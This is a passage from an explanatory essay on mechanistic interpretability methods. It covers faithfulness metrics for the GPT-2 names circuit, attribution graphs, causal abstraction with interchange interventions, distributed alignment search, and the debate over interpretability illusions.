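Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer logit difference, but note that a patch can improve it by damaging the model. In the earlier example, the corrupted run strongly favours John, with a logit difference of −3.0. A patch that destroys the model's ability to tell the names apart could bring this to 0, for a score of 0.5, even though it gives the model no information about Mary. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this. They recommend computing several metrics, since most of the compute goes into running the model.

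They have no complete solution for backup or negative heads. In one study they cite, backup components made up for about 70% of the loss, and they argue that the remaining 30% is usually visible, but the remainder can be much smaller, as with Wang's 5%. Negative heads cause trouble when researchers judge a whole circuit. A circuit with only half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones might match the full model's score exactly and so look complete. Comparing all of the model's output probabilities instead would penalise deviations in either direction, but it would also pick up changes unrelated to the task.

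### What 87% depends on

Circuits researchers themselves produced the most damaging results for circuit scores. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier papers, including those by Vig's, Meng's and Wang's groups, and found that no two used quite the same patching method. They then rescored the names circuit with other reasonable methods. Some gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

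One of these choices is whether to ablate heads or connections. Wang and colleagues had described specific connections between heads, but their faithfulness test replaced the whole output of every head outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead cut the connections that the circuit leaves out, the typical score rose well above 100%. This is awkward because cutting connections is closer to the claim Wang and colleagues made. Using activations from a single other sentence instead of an average tended to lower the score. Scores were also consistently higher for sentences that name the recipient second.

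The score also depends on whether one averages before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives the circuit a score of 2.0 / 2.05, or 98%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the circuit matches the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found scores for individual prompts in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

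Miller and colleagues argue that more than one of these methods can be correct, depending on the question the researcher is asking. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. If a researcher sets this connection to zero, the program breaks, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. If the researcher instead replaces its value with the one from another input, nothing changes, because the positions are the same.

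The same applies to the names task. Setting activations to zero tests for a circuit that both makes the model output a name and chooses which one. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves the signal that a name comes next, so it tests only the choice between names. I think the 87% therefore measures how well the heads choose a name when the rest of the model has already determined that a name comes next.

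### Circuits under statistical tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the ideal properties of a circuit into three strict tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher on any given prompt. The independence test checks whether the model's scores with the circuit removed are unrelated to the full model's scores. The minimality test checks whether each connection in the circuit matters more than random connections that the researchers add.

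They tested six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers like the one above, where researchers know the right answer, and both passed all three tests. Two came from very small models. Of these, an induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit that completes Python documentation passed only minimality. The last two came from GPT-2 Small and failed all three tests. One was the names circuit, and the other completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

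The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit scoring just below the model on every prompt would fail, however small the gap. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the two GPT-2 circuits with random ones. Both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the names circuit, and around half of those in the years circuit, without making either less faithful. So Wang and colleagues had found a real circuit, but had only approximately identified which connections belong to it.

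Removing a circuit and measuring the damage was a poor test by itself. When Shi and colleagues knocked out components by substituting activations from corrupted prompts, knocking out either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. The effect disappeared when they set activations to zero instead.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are large, and many do unrelated jobs on different inputs. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team (2025) presented a method that uses smaller units than heads and needs no corrupted prompt to start. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a model's blocks of neurons using "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such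 as being inside an acronym.

The team builds a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the neuron blocks. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because the team had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, they add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the original's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

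With these parts fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens. An attribution graph draws the features as points and the contributions as arrows. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, the arrow between them has a strength of 1. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the team prunes it to about a tenth of its points. The pruned graph explains roughly 20% less of the behaviour and often still has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then group similar features by hand and follow the strongest paths.

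In one example, the model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing that word's first letter in the right place. Those lead to features for writing "DAG", which raise the score of the answer. Interventions on the original model can test this proposed mechanism. If the graph is right, suppressing the features for one letter should weaken the "DAG" features and make the answer less likely. Ameisen and colleagues report that the results of such interventions are "generally qualitatively consistent" with their graphs, with some deviations. This is a looser standard than a faithfulness score because it depends more on whether the effects go in the expected direction than on whether they have the expected size.

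*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model far larger than GPT-2 Small. Case studies like these show that the method can produce a readable explanation, but not how often it does so for prompts that nobody hand-picked.

Holding attention fixed also means that the graph can't explain why the model attends to particular words. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence, and the team suspects that its main role is to direct attention. This limitation would matter more for the names task. A graph for the sentence about Mary and John could show a path from "Mary" to the output, but not why the model attended to Mary instead of John, which was most of what Wang and colleagues had worked out by patching.

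## Testing a stated algorithm with interchange interventions

Researchers can patch an activation without predicting the score, and they often decide what the activation does after seeing the score. Causal-abstraction researchers make the same swap, but before running the network they work out what it should output after the swap if it runs their algorithm. They call the swap an interchange intervention. In *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) tells his audience that they might know it as activation patching.

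### Two ways to add three numbers

The network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, is simple enough to show the whole procedure. It always gets the sum right, so its answers can't show how it adds the numbers. It might add a and b first and then c, or b and c first and then a.

The researcher starts by writing each possibility as a high-level model. Hypothesis 1 has an intermediate variable S = a + b and outputs S + c. Hypothesis 2 has an intermediate variable T = b + c and outputs a + T.

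The researcher next proposes an alignment map, which pairs the variable with a part of the network. Suppose the researcher suspects that a group of neurons in the middle of the network, L, holds the variable. L would then hold S under hypothesis 1 and T under hypothesis 2.

Now the researcher picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 9), and works out what each hypothesis predicts if L takes its value from the source while everything else runs on the base:

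- Hypothesis 1: S is 4 + 5 = 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.
- Hypothesis 2: T is 5 + 9 = 14, so the output should be 1 + 14 = 15.

The researcher then makes the same swap at L in the network and reads the output. An output of 12 supports hypothesis 1, and 15 supports hypothesis 2. If the output stays at 6, the swap had no effect. If it is 18, L may hold the sum of all three numbers.

With (4, 5, 6) as the source, hypothesis 1 predicts 9 + 3 = 12 and hypothesis 2 predicts 1 + 11 = 12, so this pair can't distinguish the two hypotheses, whatever the network does. If a′, b′ and c′ are the source numbers, hypothesis 1 predicts a′ + b′ + c and hypothesis 2 predicts a + b′ + c′. These are equal whenever a′ − a = c′ − c, and here both differences are 3.

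Geiger and colleagues used this pair to introduce the method in 2021. The choice didn't matter there because they were illustrating a single hypothesis. In a later post for the Stanford AI Lab, the group used (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6), for which the two hypotheses predict 14 and 12.

Even a good pair can't separate every hypothesis. A third hypothesis is that the network adds a and c first. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 9), this hypothesis predicts 4 + 9 + 2 = 15, the same as hypothesis 2. To separate those two, the researcher needs a pair in which a and b change by different amounts.

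### The condition for an abstraction

One successful swap is a piece of evidence. For the high-level model to be a causal abstraction of the network, the two must agree under every intervention that the alignment map covers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general condition, which in simplified notation is:

τ(Nᵢ) = H_ω(i)

Here N is the network, H is the high-level model, i is an intervention on the network, and Nᵢ is the network's state after that intervention. The function τ translates this state into values of the high-level variables, and ω translates the intervention into one on the high-level model. Intervening on the network and then translating its state with τ must give the same result as translating the intervention with ω and applying it to H.

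In the example, i puts the neuron values from the run on (4, 5, 9) into L during the run on (1, 2, 3). We can let the network finish and then translate the result, reading L as S = 9 and the output as, say, 12. We can also translate the intervention first, as "set S to 9", and use hypothesis 1 to compute 9 + 3 = 12, which agrees with the first result. If the network had output 15, the results would disagree, and hypothesis 1 would be wrong for this alignment map.

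The translation deliberately ignores activations that the map pairs with no variable, treats a group of neurons as one variable, and counts different patterns of activation as the same value. For example, the inputs (4, 5, 9) and (3, 6, 2) may produce different activations in L, but under hypothesis 1 both patterns mean 9, so swapping one for the other must not change the output.

Researchers only have to say which neurons, L, correspond to S. The pattern L has on an input then represents the value S has on that input. This can already rule out a hypothesis. If L has identical values on (4, 5, 9) and (4, 4, 9), the same pattern would have to represent both 9 and 8, so L can't be where the network stores a + b.

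For a tiny network, researchers can check every swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built one by hand that takes two pairs of shapes as input and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They designed it to implement an algorithm with two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. With three possible shapes in each of four positions, there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 swaps for each variable and another 531,441 that replace both, each from its own source input. The network passed them all. When they trained the same kind of network instead, they could not tell from its weights whether it used this algorithm, and they needed a learned alignment map to find the variables.

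### Calculating interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers need to measure how closely they match. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposed interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output.

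Suppose that L in fact holds b + c, so hypothesis 2 is right, and a researcher tries four pairs:

| Base | Source | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (2, 0, 1) | (3, 4, 2) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (5, 1, 2) | (0, 3, 7) | 5 | 15 | 15 |

Hypothesis 2 has an IIA of 100%, and hypothesis 1 has an IIA of 50%. Hypothesis 1 would have scored 100% on the middle two pairs alone and 0% on the first and last alone. Over all possible pairs of inputs with digits from 0 to 9, it would score 6.7%. The score changes even though the network and the hypothesis stay the same, so an IIA means little unless the reader knows which pairs were tested.

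In the extreme case, if a researcher used every input as its own source, the swaps would change nothing and IIA would reduce to ordinary task accuracy.

Swaps that shouldn't change the output cause a milder version of this problem. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (2, 1, 7), a + b is 3 for both inputs, so under hypothesis 1 the output should stay at 6. Neurons that have no effect on the output would also pass this test. Geiger and colleagues therefore paid special attention in 2021 to pairs they called impactful, for which the swap should change the algorithm's output. The other pairs are still worth running because they can expose information that L isn't supposed to carry. For example, if L holds b + c, the swap above changes the output to 9.

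IIA can also reveal a mismatch that ordinary accuracy misses. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network takes two true-or-false inputs, coded as 1 and 0, and should output "true" only if both are true. The algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then combines them. The network computes two hidden values:

first hidden value = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input

second hidden value = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

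The network outputs "true" if the sum is more than 1. Two true inputs give 1.05 and no other combination gets near 1, so the network is always right.

With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping the first hidden value makes the network and the algorithm disagree. The algorithm has "true" from the source and "true" from the base, so it outputs "true". The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base and gets 0.95, so it outputs "false". They disagree because the network's first hidden value depends slightly on the second input, while the algorithm's first variable holds only the first input. Across both variables and all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, the network's output matches the algorithm's in 26 of the 32 swaps, for an IIA of 81.25%.

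No ordinary input gives the network a total of 0.95, so this failure could never occur in use. But the hypothesis was about how the network works inside, and the swap shows that the network doesn't keep the two inputs separate.

### What an exact prediction adds to patching

Suppose a swap at L changes the output of the adding network from 6 to 15. A researcher doing an ordinary patching study would record a large effect and conclude that L matters. But hypothesis 1 fails this test, because the output should have been 12. An effect larger than predicted counts against the hypothesis as much as a smaller one would.

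Components that compute different things can also have effects of the same size. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that adds four numbers, with one neuron for the sum of the first two and another for the sum of the last two. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), each neuron holds 7 and contributes 7 to the total of 14. Integrated gradients, a popular method for scoring how much each part of a network contributes to its output, gives them the same score. Swapping in values from another input, the source, can tell the two neurons apart. If the source is (1, 1, 6, 3), replacing the first neuron's value should change the total to 2 + 7 = 9, and replacing the second's should change it to 7 + 9 = 16.

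A correct prediction is stronger evidence when it is less likely to come true by chance. A sum of three digits can be anything from 0 to 27, so a network is unlikely to output 12 by accident. If a task has only two possible answers, a swap with random effects would match the prediction about half the time. The group's first real experiments used a task with two possible answers.

### Negation and quantifiers in BERT

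In the 2020 study of negation, BERT was first trained on a standard inference dataset. It then got 94% of the new sentence pairs right when they contained no "not", but only 2% when they did, apparently because it was ignoring the negation. Geiger and colleagues trained it further on some negated pairs and tested it on others, whose nouns had not been in that extra training. It got 90% of these right and did almost as well as before on the standard dataset. BERT had learned to reverse its answer when a sentence contained "not", but Geiger and colleagues still had to find out whether it did so using the small algorithm, which first finds the relation between the two nouns.

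One planned swap has as its base a pair of negated sentences that differ only in "trees" and "elms". If something is not true of trees, it isn't true of elms, so the second sentence follows from the first. The source pair has "pugs" and "dogs", so its first noun is the more specific one. If a location in the network holds the relation between the nouns, replacing its value with the source's should change the output to "neutral", because the "not" still comes from the base.

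Probes could read the relation from 34 of the 36 candidate locations, so they didn't help find the one BERT used. Random swaps pointed to the third-layer vector at the changed noun in the second sentence. The researchers didn't yet have IIA, so they reported sets of examples that all matched one another. Besides the set of 98, they found sets of 63, 47 and 37. They calculated that if the swaps had affected BERT's output at random, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 examples would have been less than one 100-millionth.

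The matching set contains 98 of the 2,678 examples, or about 4%. IIA would probably have been much higher because it counts each swap separately, while an example gets into the set only if it matches every other member.

But a set can match fully even when the hypothesis is wrong. If the adding network's L holds b + c, hypothesis 1 still makes the right prediction for every swap among inputs where a equals c. There are 100 such inputs among the 1,000 possible ones, and many of the swaps among them are impactful. The sets in BERT are therefore good evidence that this location carries something closely related to the relation between the nouns, but weaker evidence that BERT runs this particular algorithm. The set of 98 used only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns, which the researchers took as a sign of a coherent area of meaning. It could equally mean that BERT uses the algorithm,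 or something that resembles it, only for certain words.

The 2021 study used a harder algorithm. In one pair from the quantifier dataset, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The algorithm builds up to the verdict by computing the relations between matching phrases. For instance, it computes that "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread". Setting that relation to "unrelated" by hand changes the verdict to "neutral".

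Geiger and colleagues tested the algorithm's 14 intermediate variables one at a time, each with a simplified version of the algorithm that kept only that variable. They looked for each variable in 11 of BERT's 12 layers, for a total of 154 sets of experiments averaging 1.15 hours each. Trying every location was infeasible, so within each layer they tried only the positions of the relevant words and a few special tokens. At each location they ran a million swaps, one for every ordered pair of 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly. As before, they looked for the largest fully matching set, but this time it had to include at least one impactful swap.

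For almost every variable, BERT matched the algorithm on a significant number of the 1,000 examples. The LSTM matched it on much smaller sets of examples. The relation between the two objects, such as "stale bread" and "bread", showed up best in BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective in the first sentence. Probes detected that relation at nearly every location, while the swaps found it at only a few.

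The training procedure makes the BERT result less surprising. Each training example came with 11 extra ones that required labelling the relation between two matching phrases, so BERT was also trained on the algorithm's intermediate steps. Without these extra examples, its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%. The experiments therefore don't show that BERT would learn natural logic without them. The comparison with the LSTM is still informative, because the LSTM was trained on the same extra examples.

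### Training a network to use the algorithm

If a network doesn't follow an algorithm, researchers can train it to. In interchange intervention training, they perform a swap, compare the network's output with the one the high-level model predicts, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. They usually do this alongside ordinary training. The adding network would be trained to output 9 for (1, 3, 5), and to output 14 when L's values are replaced with those from (4, 5, 6). Backpropagation goes through both the base run and the source run, so the network learns both to store a + b in L and to use that sum to compute its output.

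Geiger and colleagues prove that if this training error reaches zero, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. In their true-or-false network, a single update raised IIA from 81.25% to 100%.

They also tested interchange intervention training on an image task. Each image shows four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training images left out certain digits in certain positions, and the test images included them. An ordinary image classifier got 99% of the training images right and none of the test images. With interchange intervention training, it got 94% of the test images right, and its IIA on them rose from 21% to 95%. But this depended on also swapping digits between positions, which teaches the network to treat a digit the same way wherever it appears. Without those swaps, its test accuracy was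 0.09%.

The gains were smaller on a task in which a network follows written commands in a grid world. For action sequences longer than any in training, accuracy rose from 6% to 10%, and to 26% when the researchers also trained the network to predict the intermediate variables directly.

On the quantifier sentences, the method brought both accuracy and IIA to nearly 100% when the researchers assigned the chosen variable to BERT's sixth layer or a later one. They also trained another BERT on extra sentences made by exchanging phrases between examples. It too became perfect at the task, but its IIA stayed very low because, unlike the first network, it did not compute the chosen variable where the researchers had assigned it.

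A high IIA after this training shows that the training worked, but it isn't evidence of how a network does the task when it hasn't been trained to use a particular algorithm.

### Where the algorithm comes from

The procedure needs a good algorithm to start with, and for the modular-addition network, researchers found one only through exploration. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that researchers must discover the right high-level variables, and that it is an open question which ways of building them from low-level quantities are legitimate. Its tests on simulated systems use hand-built alignment maps, and the results support only specific variants of causal abstraction.

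A failed test is also hard to interpret. If hypothesis 1 has a low IIA at L, the network may not compute a + b, or it may store it somewhere else. In their Stanford AI Lab post, Geiger's group concede that the number of possible alignments is "astronomically large", and say they have used probes and attribution methods to guess which ones to try. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that comparing two networks in this top-down way takes a lot of work, because researchers must first interpret each network fully.

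A successful test is also limited, because it covers only what the researcher wrote down. If hypothesis 1 passes every swap, the network adds a and b first, but it might do so with rotations or a memorised table. Other algorithms might also pass, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that many can fit the same network.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues reply that in many contexts it is "quite straightforward" to devise a simple algorithm for a task. They think the crucial question is when such an algorithm faithfully describes what the network does, and that without a test, researchers risk telling just-so stories. Their reply is convincing for arithmetic, logic and some of grammar, but less so for explaining why a chat model refuses a request, since nobody has a short algorithm to propose for that.

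The algorithm doesn't have to be complete. In both BERT studies, the researchers tested one variable at a time and left most of the network's computation unexplained. It also doesn't matter where the idea came from. Someone who explores a network as Nanda does and comes to suspect that L holds b + c can write that down and test it like any other hypothesis.

Some recent work tries to learn the high-level model from data instead. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm for finding causes can recover a valid high-level model from observations of a system. The proof assumes, roughly, that each high-level factor has some low-level variables that only it influences and some that influence only it. This is a strong assumption for a language model, because a single neuron can serve many functions.

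*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) offers a more practical way to improve a poor hypothesis. The method sorts inputs into groups and looks for those on which the proposed algorithm is almost perfect, even if its overall IIA is low. In the adding network, hypothesis 1 would work perfectly within any group of inputs with the same difference between a and c. A researcher who noticed this could suspect that L holds c instead of a, and then test b + c. The paper reports that sorting inputs helped to refine the hypothesis step by step in a toy logic task. Researchers must still supply a task and a first hypothesis, and most hypotheses tested so far have had a single variable. With several interacting variables, large groups with a high IIA may be hard to find.

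## Learning where a variable is stored

In the examples so far, researchers matched each variable with a group of neurons or a whole activation vector. But a network can also store a value as a pattern across many neurons, each of which is also part of other patterns. Paul Smolensky, David Rumelhart and others described such "distributed representations" in 1986, and the circuits community encountered the same thing when it found single neurons that respond to unrelated concepts. In such a network, swapping the values of a few neurons changes parts of several variables at once.

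### Swapping along a direction

Suppose two neurons have the values (2, 0) on the base input and (1, 3) on the source input, and a later layer reads their sum. We want to give the base run the source's sum, 4, and change nothing else. Swapping only the first neuron gives (1, 0), with a sum of 1, and swapping only the second gives (2, 3), with a sum of 5. Swapping both gives the right sum but also changes the difference between the two neurons, which may encode another variable.

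The sum corresponds to the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which has length 1. To find how far a vector reaches along v, we add its two numbers and divide by √2. The base reaches √2 and the source 2√2, so the swap moves the base along v by the missing √2:

patched = (2, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (3, 1)

The result has the source's sum, 4, and the base's difference, 2.

We can get the same answer by rotating the axes 45 degrees, so that the first axis points along v. The base becomes (√2, −√2) and the source (2√2, √2). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (2√2, −√2), and rotating back gives (3, 1). The procedure is the same with hundreds of neurons, except that a variable may occupy several rotated coordinates, which together form a subspace.

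### Distributed alignment search

Researchers don't know in advance which rotation to use. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed learning it with a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher chooses a high-level model, a layer, and the number of rotated coordinates for each variable. The program then rotates the activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. As in interchange intervention training, gradient descent reduces the gap between the network's output and the high-level model's prediction, but it changes the rotation instead of the network's weights.

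Geiger and colleagues show why this matters with a variant of their network that keeps its two inputs separate, but not in separate neurons. The network should output "true" only if both inputs are true. Its two hidden values are the inputs, coded as 1 and 0, rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true). If the first hidden value stands for the first input, replacing the base's value with the source's should give "true". But the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate again, the total is 1.88 and the network outputs "true". With that rotation, IIA is 100%.

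They then studied a network trained on the task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. In the network's first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two comparisons with an IIA of 100%. A brute-force search over groups of neurons scored at most 60%, and chance is about 50%. They also searched the left pair's subspace for the identity of the first object, which scored 51%. The subspace therefore seems to encode whether the objects match, but not which objects they are.

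BERT gave a different result on the negation sentences. DAS again reached 100% IIA, with one subspace for "not" and another for the relation between the two nouns. But the second search could split the relation's subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two nouns. Despite the perfect IIA for the relation, the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation itself, and later layers could work out the relation from them.

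These scores come from the swaps used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three runs, so they don't show how well the rotations work on new inputs. The paper also prints the same nine brute-force scores for BERT as for the equality network, probably by mistake, so it's unclear how much DAS improved on brute force for BERT.

### Boundless DAS and the Alpaca experiment

In DAS the researcher still has to guess how many coordinates a variable needs. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, a full search would mean running DAS 1,024 times. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number during training. It gives each variable a block of adjacent rotated coordinates with movable boundaries. Early in training the boundaries are soft, so a coordinate near one might take 70% of its value from the source and 30% from the base. The program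 gradually sharpens the boundaries until it swaps each coordinate completely or not at all.

Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to output "Yes" if the amount was within the range and "No" otherwise. It was right 85% of the time. They wrote down four algorithms that solve the task and searched for each one's variables in seven layers. They also measured IIA with random rotations.

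| Algorithm | What its variables hold | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

The first two algorithms are compatible, since the first is a simplified version of the second. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the two boundaries separately. The most convincing evidence came from reusing a rotation in new settings. A rotation trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 scored 94% there and 95% on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. For the two-boundary algorithm, IIA was still 83% after they put irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when Alpaca had to answer "True"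 or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, their method can miss variables stored in a highly non-linear way. A yes-or-no variable can fit along one direction, but a midpoint can take hundreds of values, and Alpaca might store it in a form that no rotation isolates.

### How a swap can open a dormant pathway

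DAS keeps any direction that makes the output change as predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can be a direction the network doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example has one input, x, and three hidden neurons with the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the network copies x. The first neuron is disconnected because it doesn't feed into the output. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third neuron carries x to the output.

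With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third neuron changes the output to 5, as it should. A swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also changes the output to 5, even though it leaves the third neuron alone. The first two neurons add up to 1 on the base and 5 on the source, so the swap adds 2 to each of them, which gives hidden values of (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected first neuron differs between the two inputs, and the swap passes that difference to the dormant second neuron, which changes the output. In an ordinary run, neither neuron carries x to the output.

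Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the names task. They used DAS to search for a single direction that stores whether the recipient's name comes first or second. The S-inhibition heads send this information to the name movers. They searched both the running vector after layer 8 and the block of neurons in layer 8. That block sits between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. It was also a likely place for disconnected directions, because its 3,072 neurons add only 768 numbers to the running vector. At least 2,304 dimensions of its activity therefore have no effect.

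They tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. The table shows how much of the logit difference each swap removed and how often the model then preferred the wrong name, as intended. If a swap removed more than 100%, the model favoured the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the neuron block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
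| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole neuron block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the running vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the neuron block appears to carry the name's position, yet swapping the entire block, which includes that direction, has no useful effect. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when the researchers remove the part of it that later layers can't read. The direction in the running vector passes both checks. The researchers had separately computed the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, and the running vector's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with it, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

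The most damaging result came when the researchers replaced the neuron block's weights with random numbers. They could still find a direction there, and its effect was even stronger. That direction can't reflect anything the block learned in training.

They found the same pattern with facts. In GPT-2 XL, swapping one direction in a neuron block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part or swapped the whole block. They also showed that for layers 20 to 35, Meng and colleagues' weight edits are nearly equivalent to changes along a single direction of this kind. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues had observed this.

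Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common. They argue that whenever one component sends information to a later one through the running vector, any neuron block in between is likely to contain a misleading direction. DAS found the good direction as well as the bad one, and they don't reject the method. They advise researchers to search the running vector, because everything later layers use at that position has to pass through it, and to check which components write to the direction and which read from it.

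### The reply, and what remains disputed

Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The exchange was friendly. Geiger had helped write parts of the first paper, and all three of its authors commented on a draft of the reply.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights map to zero, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. Their example is the third neuron in the copying network, with direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees carries x. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject a correct direction.

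This calculation leaves the remainder shorter than length 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a swap for directions of length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but if we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 and repeat the swap, the output is 5, so there is no loss. The check still fails in this network, but now because the output weights read only one direction. Every candidate therefore leaves the same remainder after rescaling, and the misleading direction passes too. In GPT-2, the neuron block's output weights read 768 dimensions, so the check can distinguish between directions there.

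Their criticism of the experiments is partly right. They read an IIA of 4% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. They add that the fall in logit difference can look large when nothing has happened. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model's answer stays the same. That is true, but GPT-2's usual logit difference on this task is far larger. Removing 46.7% of it would cut the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a real effect. Makelov and colleagues had also argued that three such components together could change the answer.

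The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say this matches the network to a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and that many directions could produce such a match. They would instead train each direction on many examples and test it on others. The names experiment used separate test sentences, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

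Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment and got nearly the same scores, 70% for the running vector and 4% for the neuron block. They also used DAS to follow the name's position through layer 8. IIA was 11% before the layer, 48% for the combined output of its attention heads and 69% after the layer. But no single head scored above 0%. The two S-inhibition heads in that layer scored less than 20% together, although leaving out either of them lowered the score most. This suggests that the information is spread over more heads than the original circuit implies.

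The two groups therefore agree about where DAS works on this task, but they still disagree about what a swap through a dormant pathway shows. Wu and colleagues say it reveals how the network represents information, and that a good method should be able to discover this. Makelov and colleagues concede that the neuron block might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely because it would have to happen in nearly every block between two communicating components.

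The copying network can't settle the question, because Makelov and colleagues show that rotating its hidden layer makes the misleading direction take over the role of the third neuron. Swapping along that direction creates activations the network never produces, but so does swapping the third neuron, which gives (1, 0, 5), so this is no reason to reject only the direction. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the neuron block with other components. The case for calling the direction an illusion is therefore stronger if heads and neuron blocks are the network's real parts, since that would be a reason to forbid such mixing. The random weights seem to me to favour Makelov and colleagues on the narrower question of whether this block helps GPT-2 do the task.

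### When the map can do the work

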